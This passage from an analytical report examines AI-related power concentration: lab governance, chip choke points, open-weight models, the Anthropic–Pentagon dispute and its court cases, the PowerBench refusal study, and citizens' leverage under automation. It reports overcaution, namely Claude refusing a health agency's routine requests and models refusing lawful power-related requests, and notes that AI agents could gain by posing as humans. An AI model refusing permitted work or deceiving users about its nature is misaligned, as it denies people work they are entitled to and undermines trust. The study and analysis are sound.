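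A shareholder with 50.1% of the votes wins every vote decided by simple majority. By the coalition count used for the appeals board, the founders' company is a minimal coalition by itself on those votes, and the other shareholders have no voting power even though they cast 49.9% of the votes. If the founders decide among themselves by simple majority, four people can determine the outcome.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do this without losing voting control. Their control ends only after the number of founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days. At least five of the seven would have to leave, and outside investors have no obvious way to make that happen.

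The trust is the main check on the founders, because a board of directors can normally dismiss a chief executive. The trust's power has no end date, but its terms allow for amendment, so an assessor should find out who can amend them. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. If a similar rule applies now, the founders can block any change to the trust but can't make one alone.

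One body, a nonprofit foundation, has formal control of OpenAI. Under the restructuring completed in October 2025, the foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, although it received only about a quarter of the shares. Nearly the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's board at the time, which made it less likely that one would overrule the other.

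OpenAI's history also shows that a board can have the formal authority to make a decision without the power to make it last. In November 2023 its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

Meta is the simplest case. Mark Zuckerberg's special shares carry ten votes each, which has given him around 60% of the votes with roughly an eighth of the equity. He can therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined and replace directors who oppose him. Voting shares don't measure how far a company's leader could turn such control into control of a state.

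### Why market share is not political authority

A company with a large market share has little power over customers who can go elsewhere. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI computing power, but about four-fifths of Google's AI computing power comes from chips that Google designed, so Nvidia could slow Google down but probably couldn't stop it from training models. Nvidia also depends on its customers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and cutting one off would hurt both sides.

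A small market share can greatly understate a company's power if the company is a choke point, a supplier that others need and can't replace in time. The Dutch company ASML receives only a minority of chipmakers' spending on equipment, but it is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the most advanced chips.

The same can happen on a small scale. Suppose the benefits agency's supplier has 1% of the national market for government software. The agency pays it 4 million a year, and switching to an equally good rival at the same price would have a one-time cost of 6 million. Over a three-year contract, the supplier could raise its price by almost 2 million a year before switching became cheaper. It could also refuse when the minister asks it to change the criteria for back pain, and the minister would have to decide whether the change was worth 6 million. These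 figures are invented, but an assessor could find real ones in contracts and tenders, and could not work them out from the supplier's market share.

Governments also have powers that companies lack. They can license, tax, break up or seize a business, and Nvidia's dominance of the market did not protect it from US export controls. In the first quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold about 362,000 of its H20 chips, a model designed to comply with US export rules for China. The US government then tightened its controls, and Epoch AI estimates that sales fell to 153,000 in the next quarter and 17,000 in the one after.

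Stead and Hobbs worry that a company could control infrastructure a government can't do without, and use it to dictate terms and resist regulation. They regard the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as an early warning, although in that dispute the government also put pressure on the company. To show that concentration has shifted authority, an assessor would need to find a public decision that came out differently because of something the dominant firm did or threatened. Without such evidence, the assessor can still ask what the government could use instead, how soon it could switch, and what it could do to the supplier in return.

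### Open-weight models, falling prices and public computing

The best evidence that control is spreading comes from downloadable open-weight models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A benefits agency could probably do very well with a model four months behind the best. Once the agency had downloaded the model, the developer couldn't withdraw or change that copy without the agency's consent.

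The agency wouldn't need much hardware either. Suppose each of its 100,000 claims a year involves 50,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models process. That averages about 160 tokens a second, which one server with eight modern chips should be able to handle. Epoch estimates $37,000 for one of Nvidia's B200 chips, so eight would cost about $300,000.

Being four months behind matters more in a contest, and could be decisive when one side uses AI to find security flaws in the other's software. If progress speeds up, the same four-month lag becomes a larger gap in ability. The comparison leaves out models that laboratories use internally but haven't released, so the real gap between the leading laboratories and everyone else is probably wider. A small number of companies, many of them Chinese, make the best open-weight models and could stop publishing new ones.

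Computing power is also getting cheaper. At Epoch's estimated prices, computing power equivalent to one Nvidia H100 cost about $38,000 in the first half of 2022 using the A100, the H100's predecessor, and about $15,000 in 2025 using the newer B200. Lower prices let more people run any given model, but do less to help them catch up with the largest companies, which benefit from the lower prices too.

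Some governments are paying for their own computing power. *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (Xinhua, November 2026) reports that Europe plans to build seven large AI computing centres for about €30 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Platformonomics, 2026) puts the combined planned investment of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at between $735 billion and $750 billion for 2026. The European plan would cost around a twentieth of that, though not all of the companies' spending is for AI.

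Europe is therefore unlikely to overtake those companies by this route, but public computing can affect who holds authority without matching Google's. If a government can run the systems that its courts, tax office and benefits agencies rely on, a foreign supplier has much less to threaten it with. Running those systems takes far less computing power than training the best model in the world.

### The hardware they all need

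Open-weight models and public data centres still need advanced chips, which have few alternative suppliers. TSMC makes both Nvidia's and Google's chips, so buying from Google instead of Nvidia doesn't remove the dependence on TSMC. GO Markets, a broker, reports that Google plans to use TSMC for its next generation of chips as well. Huawei is trying to build a Chinese alternative, but it supplied only 3.4% of the computing power sold in the third quarter of 2025.

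China is also the best evidence that a country's share of AI hardware doesn't fully determine how capable its models are. Its companies have produced open-weight models only months behind the best American ones while owning about a twentieth of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented computing power as belonging to the cloud company, so the Chinese developers may have used considerably more than they own. But renting would make them dependent on foreign cloud companies, and a government that can regulate those companies could regulate the developers through them.

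Losing access to new chips would also take time to have its full effect, because the old ones would keep working. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. A country that could buy no more chips would therefore lose more than two-thirds of its share of that capacity within a year, and its laboratories would soon struggle to keep up. But the benefits agency could keep deciding claims with its eight chips for several years.

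## Testing whose rules govern AI used by the state

The benefits agency could own its eight chips and still run a model trained to follow rules that someone else wrote. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues claim that these rules come with the model, so some authority passes from elected officials to the few people who wrote them. They call this "normative centralization."

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues contrast AI with older choke points such as SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. Whoever controls SWIFT can cut a country off, but has little influence over what its banks pay for while they are connected. A model's rules can affect a ministry's work while the service runs normally, because they shape what advice the model gives and which requests it declines. They think this applies even when an American developer supplies American agencies.

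The claim mixes power with authority. Governments don't recognise any right for developers to make public policy, and developers rarely assert one. An assessor can test whether officials act differently because of a rule that a company wrote, and see what happens when officials object to the rule.

### How a developer's rules reach an office

In a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US government, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in unusual detail how an AI developer can limit the use of its models. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow certain values, so the model itself may decline a task. In the commercial version, separate software looks for activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy that prohibits certain uses.

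In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's requests, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases that are routine for the agency would look suspicious from a stranger. Anthropic worked with the government to solve the problem, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had set the limits maliciously or carelessly. For a while, though, a rule written for the public restricted what a government agency could do with the software.

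The version for national security work, Claude Gov, gives Anthropic much less control. Its monitoring software can't block anything, and it records risk scores that Anthropic can't see. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic therefore has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which is only a promise in a contract.

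Officials can break a rule in a contract more easily than they can overcome a refusal trained into the model, but the contract rule is also easier to notice. Suppose the invented benefits agency's contract forbids it to use the model for fraud investigations. The minister can read that clause and try to negotiate its removal. If the developer has trained the model to give people the benefit of the doubt when they describe pain, the agency will approve more claims and may never learn why.

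An assessor can look for such effects by writing 200 test claims for which the statute and the developer's published rules give different answers, then counting how often the model follows each. Running a second developer's model on the same claims also helps. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that public bodies run several models in parallel and check where they disagree. Comparing models will miss any rule that all the developers share.

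### The conflict test

Open disagreements give the clearest evidence of who has power. To apply the conflict test, researchers find a case where a developer and a government wanted different things, and record who gave way and what each side lost.

Sometimes neither the government nor the developer gives way, and they stop working together. The assessor then needs to know whether the government can still carry out its policy using another supplier's model. If it can, the developer has power over how people use its product, but not over the policy.

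The result often depends on what each side can threaten outside the contract. Suppose, with invented figures, that the minister wants the agency's model to judge from their letters whether claimants are exaggerating their pain, and expects this to save 4 million over the three-year contract. The developer's rules forbid it. Replacing the developer would cost 6 million, so the minister drops the idea. But if the government could also shut the developer out of 60 million of other public contracts, the developer would probably change its rules. A threat of this kind was central to the largest real dispute so far.

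### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

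In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on the use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which covered autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

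Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop the rest of the government and the Pentagon's partners from working with it. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats seem contradictory, since one treats Anthropic as too dangerous to buy from and the other treats it as too important to do without.

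Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic understood that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that it could not "in good conscience" provide the access requested. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and within days the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

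Neither side gave way on the contract. Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon gave up a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". But he had told Amodei that there were many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. So Anthropic could set the terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude, but not the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons or surveillance.

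NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon says it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If that is true, the two limits did not change what the Pentagon was about to do, and their power by Dahl's measure was close to zero. They would be valuable to Anthropic because they would bind later officials, who might have other intentions.

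The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

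The estimate is Anthropic's own, and it was never tested because a judge suspended the measures on 26 March. The government later pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew that spring, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave this little weight because the suspension was already in force. Even if the estimate was several times too high, the government was threatening far more than the loss of a contract, and a smaller company might well have given in.

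### How two courts reached opposite results

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, in two letters that arrived on the same day, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains. One law, which Congress first passed in the defence act for 2011, lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive national security systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the designation under the first law in a California trial court. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) notes that challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

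Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August 2026, mostly in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The older law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system. Lin held that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is neither committing nor threatening sabotage.

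The government's position had weakened by then. In its four-page justification, it had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation, but its lawyers offered no evidence that Anthropic could do so. They also conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the designation, the official who wrote the justification had emailed Amodei about the contract to say "I think we are very close here."

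On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, reasoning that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions about regulating AI.

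Both rulings can stand because they concern different orders under different laws, and neither court can overrule the other. The 2018 law is also worded differently, covering sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so a supplier could fall under it without being an adversary. In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including the parts contractors supply. It can't make those contractors stop using Claude in their other work, and Trump's ban doesn't bind civilian agencies.

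The two rulings' accounts of why the government acted are much harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that the government would not have taken these measures over the contract alone, while the D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that the contract was the reason. An assessor who reads only one of the rulings will understand the dispute differently depending on which one it is.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects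 the full court to rehear the case because in three major cases since 2018 the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### Private veto or punished check?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the same case more calmly. It argues that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter an essential technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. If Amodei's company decides which lawful operations the military may carry out with its main AI system, voters lose control over part of defence policy, because they can't remove him.

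A Pentagon official's account supports this reading. According to the official, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but commanders would have good reason to object to needing a supplier's permission.

On the other reading, the executive punished a company for being one of the few obstacles to dangerous uses of AI. A developer's limits might make up for some of the resistance that O'Keefe and colleagues fear losing when obedient models replace human subordinates. If the government can ruin a company for keeping such limits, other companies will be less willing to set them.

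Both readings overstate what Anthropic could do. It couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude or turn the model off, so it had no reliable way to veto an operation or to learn that one had broken the contract. It could still restrict use through training, because a model trained to refuse a task can stop it without anyone at the company knowing. This makes the D.C. Circuit's concern about built-in restrictions stronger than Hegseth's complaint about contract terms.

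Each of the government's measures also needs to be judged separately. Refusing to buy a product whose terms it dislikes is ordinary procurement, and Lin herself wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier. Wanting to avoid a private veto over the military could explain removing Claude from weapons systems. But that concern can't explain why the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army should not use it for its accounts, so those measures look like punishment.

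Congress had a role mainly through the two supply-chain laws, which it passed before the dispute. The older one requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical notices that did not include this explanation. Congress could also settle the underlying question by deciding when the military may use autonomous weapons or AI surveillance. Those rules would apply to every supplier's model, and voters could hold their representatives responsible for them. Amodei's point that existing law was not written for AI surveillance is a reason to pass new laws rather than rely on a clause in one company's contract.

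### When the supplier is foreign

The Pentagon could sanction Anthropic because Anthropic is an American company. A government that buys AI from a foreign company has fewer ways to retaliate against it, and the company may have to obey another country's law.

In February 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported that May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court during the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection". Who decided to disconnect him remains disputed, as does whether Microsoft would have insisted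 if the court had refused.

Nobody disputes that Khan lost the service after the sanctions. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would reduce its exposure by replacing Microsoft's office software with an open-source package from Germany. That decision is better evidence of dependence than the argument about the email account, because an institution doesn't usually change all its office software unless it thinks the risk is real.

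The case concerned email, not AI, and the rule came from the US government. Microsoft has also enforced its own rules against a foreign state. In September 2025 it disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit after the Guardian reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said its terms bar the mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere. Microsoft, like Anthropic, had power over its own product but probably had little power over the surveillance.

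An assessor looking at a foreign supplier should ask whether each rule comes from the company or its home state. A government can try to negotiate over the company's usage policy, but the company may be legally required to follow its home state's sanctions. Neither the company nor its home state can withdraw an open-weight model that the government has downloaded, but the model still has the values its developer trained into it.

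### Whom models help to gain power

Courts never consider most of those values, so researchers have to look for them in the models' answers. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help people who want to shift power. It used 576 requests for help in settings such as government, work or the media. The user may gain power without anyone losing any, take power from someone else, or reduce a third party's power without gaining anything. None of these requests involves illegal or harmful means. Another 192 requests, used as controls, shift no power but touch on subjects that models tend to refuse, such as dark fiction.

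Martorell and colleagues gave these to 24 models, half from American and half from Chinese developers, and changed details such as the user's nationality. An automated judge marked each of nearly 500,000 answers as a refusal or not. People also marked 60 of these answers, and the judge's marks matched those of the majority 88% of the time. The table shows the results for the basic English version, averaged across models.

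| What the user asks for | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power at nobody's expense | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power, with no gain to the user | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control requests that shift no power | 20.3% |

All 24 models had the same ranking of refusal rates across the three kinds of power request. Models refused 13.8% of requests to take power from one person and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society, while the control requests showed no such trend. The models were more reluctant than average to fulfil requests about government. The user's existing power made little difference to their responses.

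The test counts refusals but doesn't measure whether they were justified. Whether a 41.3% refusal rate is too high or too low depends on the requests. These involve only lawful means, so some refusals may have denied help to people entitled to it, such as a minister planning an unpopular but legal reform.

Models were more likely to refuse users who claimed to be AI agents than human users. The claim roughly doubled the odds of refusal (refusals divided by other answers) for all three kinds of power request and raised them by about 40% for the control requests. Martorell and colleagues note that this gives AI agents a reason to pose as humans.

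Nationality had smaller effects. The odds of refusal were about 16% lower when a request would help foreigners take power from Americans than when it would help Americans take power from foreigners. When nobody stood to lose, the models slightly favoured American users. Raw refusal rates for the American and Chinese sides differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. A gap that small would be hard to notice in any one office, but it could matter over millions of conversations.

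In PowerBench, the bias against the United States was about the same in Chinese and American models, and the developer's country had no statistically clear effect on how often models refused. On this one measure, the results don't support the worry of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues that a model's rules may reflect the priorities of its developer's home country. A government might still import another country's values in other ways, for example through the arguments a model treats as respectable.

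Individual models differed much more, with average refusal rates for the power requests ranging from 1.0% to 35.1%. A government's choice of supplier can therefore also determine how often the model refuses its staff. This variety counts against centralisation, as long as a government can choose freely.

An average across models can hide a language bias in the one a government buys. Averaged across all the models, refusal rates in the eight languages differed by at most five percentage points for any kind of request. Individual models had stronger biases, but against different languages, so the biases mostly cancelled out in the average. A government that uses a single model in all its offices is exposed to that model's full bias. If the invented agency serves speakers of Hindi and French, it should test its own model in both languages.

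The models also answered with reasoning switched off, and Martorell and colleagues found that switching it on lowered refusal rates on average across eight models. Each user made only one request, but a persistent person might get help on the third attempt. A refusal by one model may not affect anyone's power if the user can switch to another. An agency could reduce these problems by running the same kind of test on the exact model version it uses, with real requests from its staff.

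### Why open conflicts are a biased sample

A more basic weakness of the conflict test is that people rarely start conflicts they expect to lose. Officials may never ask for something the supplier would forbid, and suppliers may drop a rule before a government complains about it. Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions applies here, as it does to caseworkers who guess what their managers want.

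Suppose that in one year the benefits agency's managers think of 40 new ways to use their model. They drop 25 because they expect the supplier to refuse. They ask about the other 15, and the supplier accepts 12 at once. The remaining three lead to open disputes, and the agency wins two. An assessor who counts only disputes will find that the agency usually wins, but the supplier's rules blocked 26 of the 40 ideas, or 65%, and 25 of those never reached a dispute. Counting disputes could also understate the state's influence, if a supplier quietly gives up rules that it expects a powerful ministry to attack.

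Before its dispute with the Pentagon became public, Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work and privately agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. The public saw the company refuse to yield on two limits, but the government had already won on most of the others.

Disputes that reach a court are an even less representative sample. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that people tend to settle when they can predict the result, so the cases that go to judgment are disproportionately close ones. One court ruled for Anthropic and another for the Pentagon, but we can therefore infer little from those rulings about how the two sides' power compares in general.

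The effect on other companies may matter more than the effect on Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work at major AI companies warned that the government's treatment of Anthropic would discourage open debate about the technology. Both groups supported Anthropic's case, and their statements do not prove that anyone has changed their behaviour.

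Contracts would be better evidence. An assessor could compare the restrictions in AI developers' agreements with the Pentagon before and after 27 February 2026, allowing for the "any lawful use" order that Hegseth gave in January. If developers also loosened their terms for civilian agencies, which that order didn't cover, fear of similar treatment would be a likely explanation. To look for suppliers' influence on agencies, the assessor could ask agency staff in confidence which uses they had abandoned because they expected a supplier to refuse, then check their answers against early drafts and emails.

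## Measuring how far rulers still depend on citizens

Citizens, like suppliers, have power over a government when they can withhold something it needs. Coalition counts and contract reviews wouldn't show citizens losing this power, because the same voters would still elect a parliament that could overrule every agency.

### How the argument works

The argument has four steps:

1. Democratic governments listen to citizens partly because they need their work, taxes, military service and cooperation.
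2. AI and robots become able to provide much of this more cheaply.
3. Employers and governments adopt them widely enough to need far fewer people.
4. Governments that need citizens less concede less to them, even if everyone can still vote.

Historical evidence can help test whether governments listen to citizens because they need them, and labour statistics can show whether employers are replacing people. It is harder to test whether a government would stop listening once it no longer needed its citizens, because AI has not yet brought any country to that point.

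In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel argues from history that democracy may not last. Nearly all states in the past five thousand years were dictatorships, and democracy has been common for only about two hundred. Other trends of that length have reversed, including the spread of democracy in ancient Greece. Garfinkel suspects that industrialisation partly explains why democracy spread in modern times, and that automation could undo this effect in two ways. Elites would have less to fear from refusing people's demands, because strikes and draft resistance would no longer hurt them. They would also have more to lose by agreeing, because people without wages would probably want much more redistribution, and elites would no longer get a productive workforce in return. He distrusts any single theory of democracy but would bet against democracy surviving in the long run. Von Knebel (2026),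 in *Tearing at the Seams?*, likewise argues that modern democracy arose from unusual conditions that may not last.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how rulers could come to depend less on citizens without anyone planning it. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions can't function without them. For example, a government can't treat people too badly if its police and soldiers come from among them. Companies and states that keep relying on human workers may lose to competitors that don't, so even leaders who dislike the result will feel pressure to automate.

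Kulveit and colleagues also point out that the usual remedy for lost wages, taxing AI companies and paying everybody an income, makes the political problem worse. People can then buy food, but they depend on the government for the money, while the government no longer depends on them for revenue.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus on what governments and companies gain by investing in people. A government funded by income tax benefits from building a school because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, the school would bring in much less. Drago and Laine compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or minerals instead of taxing its citizens.

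All three versions depend on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to such gradual scenarios partly because they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The assumption matters most for physical work, since chatbots can't do the work of a government's soldiers or nurses.

### Did elites share power because they had to?

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democratisation as a bargain between a ruling elite and citizens who might revolt. The elite could promise higher wages or cheaper bread, but the citizens know it can break that promise once the threat of revolt has passed. Giving them the vote is more credible because it lets them defend their gains afterwards.

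Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832 fits this account fairly well. In the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, farm labourers, who couldn't vote, smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) counted the riots within ten kilometres of each English constituency and compared the counts with the results of the 1831 election. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more politicians who favoured reform, because the riots had frightened voters.

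The bargain doesn't explain every case. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman (2012) examined transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict over resources between elites and poorer citizens in just over half of them. In the others, elites might have been fighting one another, or foreign governments might have pushed for elections. Pressure from poorer citizens seems to be a common cause of democracy but not a necessary one.

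The link between military service and the vote is more doubtful. Swedish campaigners for the vote used the slogan "one man, one vote, one rifle", and Sweden extended the vote to nearly all men within a decade of introducing conscription in 1901. But Prussia conscripted men from 1814 and kept a voting system that favoured large taxpayers until 1918. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers.

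Democracies have also survived large reductions in the size of their armies. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2014) studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and concluded that railways made mass armies possible and that precise long-range weapons later made them less useful. In 1945 the United States had about 12 million people in its armed forces, or one for every 12 inhabitants. It now has about 1.3 million on active duty, or one for every 260. Americans' voting rights expanded during that time, most importantly with the Voting Rights Act of 1965. If governments listened to people mainly because they needed them as soldiers, we'd expect those rights to have contracted. The wider argument that governments listen to people because they depend on them could still hold if work and taxes gave citizens enough leverage on their own, but citizens clearly don't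 always lose their political rights when they lose one kind of leverage.

### What oil states show

Oil states are the closest existing test of what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even outside the Middle East. His evidence suggested that oil money let governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

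Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) doubted that oil causes dictatorship. A country with weak institutions might depend on oil because it failed to develop other industries, and remain a dictatorship for reasons unrelated to oil. They followed countries over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, to see whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. Generally, they did not, and some results suggested that resources helped democracy.

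Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries. Before that, foreign companies had kept much of the profit.

If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who collects the money from AI. A government that hosts the leading AI companies could replace lost income tax by taxing their profits. A government whose citizens lose their jobs to a foreign company's software would lose the income tax and might get nothing to replace it. That government might treat its citizens badly because it was poor, but it would still depend on them. The strict form of the intelligence curse therefore threatens only countries that can tax large AI profits.

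Drago and Laine acknowledge that oil has affected countries differently. They cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with relatively high levels of democracy did not. Norway is the best-known example. Drago and Laine expect AI to be harder to resist because it won't run out, and because oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries.

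Oman and Equatorial Guinea show why welfare is a poor measure of citizens' leverage over rulers. From 1995 to 2014, both countries received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Drago and Laine quote research by Eibl and Hertog showing that Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea still had 109 infant deaths per thousand. Eibl and Hertog think rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. Omanis gained hospitals and schools but not the right to dismiss the sultan. So if a future government pays a generous income from AI profits, an assessor still needs to find out whether citizens could stop it cutting the payments.

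### Indicators of citizen leverage

Labour's share of national income is the usual starting point. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% of US GDP and describe it as remarkably stable for over a century. A narrower measure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers businesses outside farming, was about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Much of the decline in this measure happened in the 2000s, so AI can't be the main cause.

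Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital. This would help distinguish a fall in labour's share caused by AI from one caused by, say, higher rents. But statisticians would have to decide how much of a product's value came from the AI and how much from the person using it.

An assessor can measure how much tax revenue depends on people's earnings. In the 2025 fiscal year, about 84% of US federal revenue came from individual income tax and payroll taxes, and about 9% from corporate income tax. Individual income tax also covers dividends and some business profits. If two-thirds of individual income tax came from wages, wages supplied about two-thirds of all federal revenue, including payroll taxes.

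Drago and Laine suggest comparing such figures with those of oil states. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They would see a shift towards the oil states' pattern as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun. The comparison needs care because corporate tax revenue also rises when a government raises the rate.

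The number of inhabitants per police officer roughly indicates how many people a state needs to keep order. England and Wales have about 146,000 police officers for some 62 million people, or one for every 420. A state that wants to watch everyone needs many more. Page (2026) notes in *AI and democracy* that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants towards the end, or roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. If software did the listening and one analyst could follow up its alerts about 6,000 people (an invented figure), the Stasi would have needed about 2,700 people instead of 280,000.

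An assessor should count everyone whose refusal could stop an operation, including mechanics and analysts, because counting only the people nearest the machine can be misleading. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2011 that the US Air Force needed 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, but fewer than 100 for an F-16 fighter mission, even though the Predator has no pilot on board.

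| What citizens can withhold | Indicator | Recent value |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Labour's share of income, United States | About 60% of GDP, or 54% in nonfarm business |
| Taxes | Federal revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, United States | About 84% |
| Police work | Inhabitants per police officer, England and Wales | About 420 |
| Military service | Inhabitants per active-duty service member, United States | About 260 |
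| Work, through strikes | Working time lost in large strikes, United States, 2023 | About 0.04% |

The strike figure comes from the 16.7 million working days that Americans lost in large strikes in 2023, an unusually busy year. The figure doesn't mean that strikers have little leverage, because employers who expect a strike to succeed often settle before it starts. A union too weak to strike also loses no working days.

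These indicators measure only what Dahl calls the base of citizens' power. They don't show how much more likely a government is to change a decision when citizens draw on that base. To measure that, an assessor needs to look at whether strikes and protests in actual disputes win less than similar ones used to.

### What a strike costs

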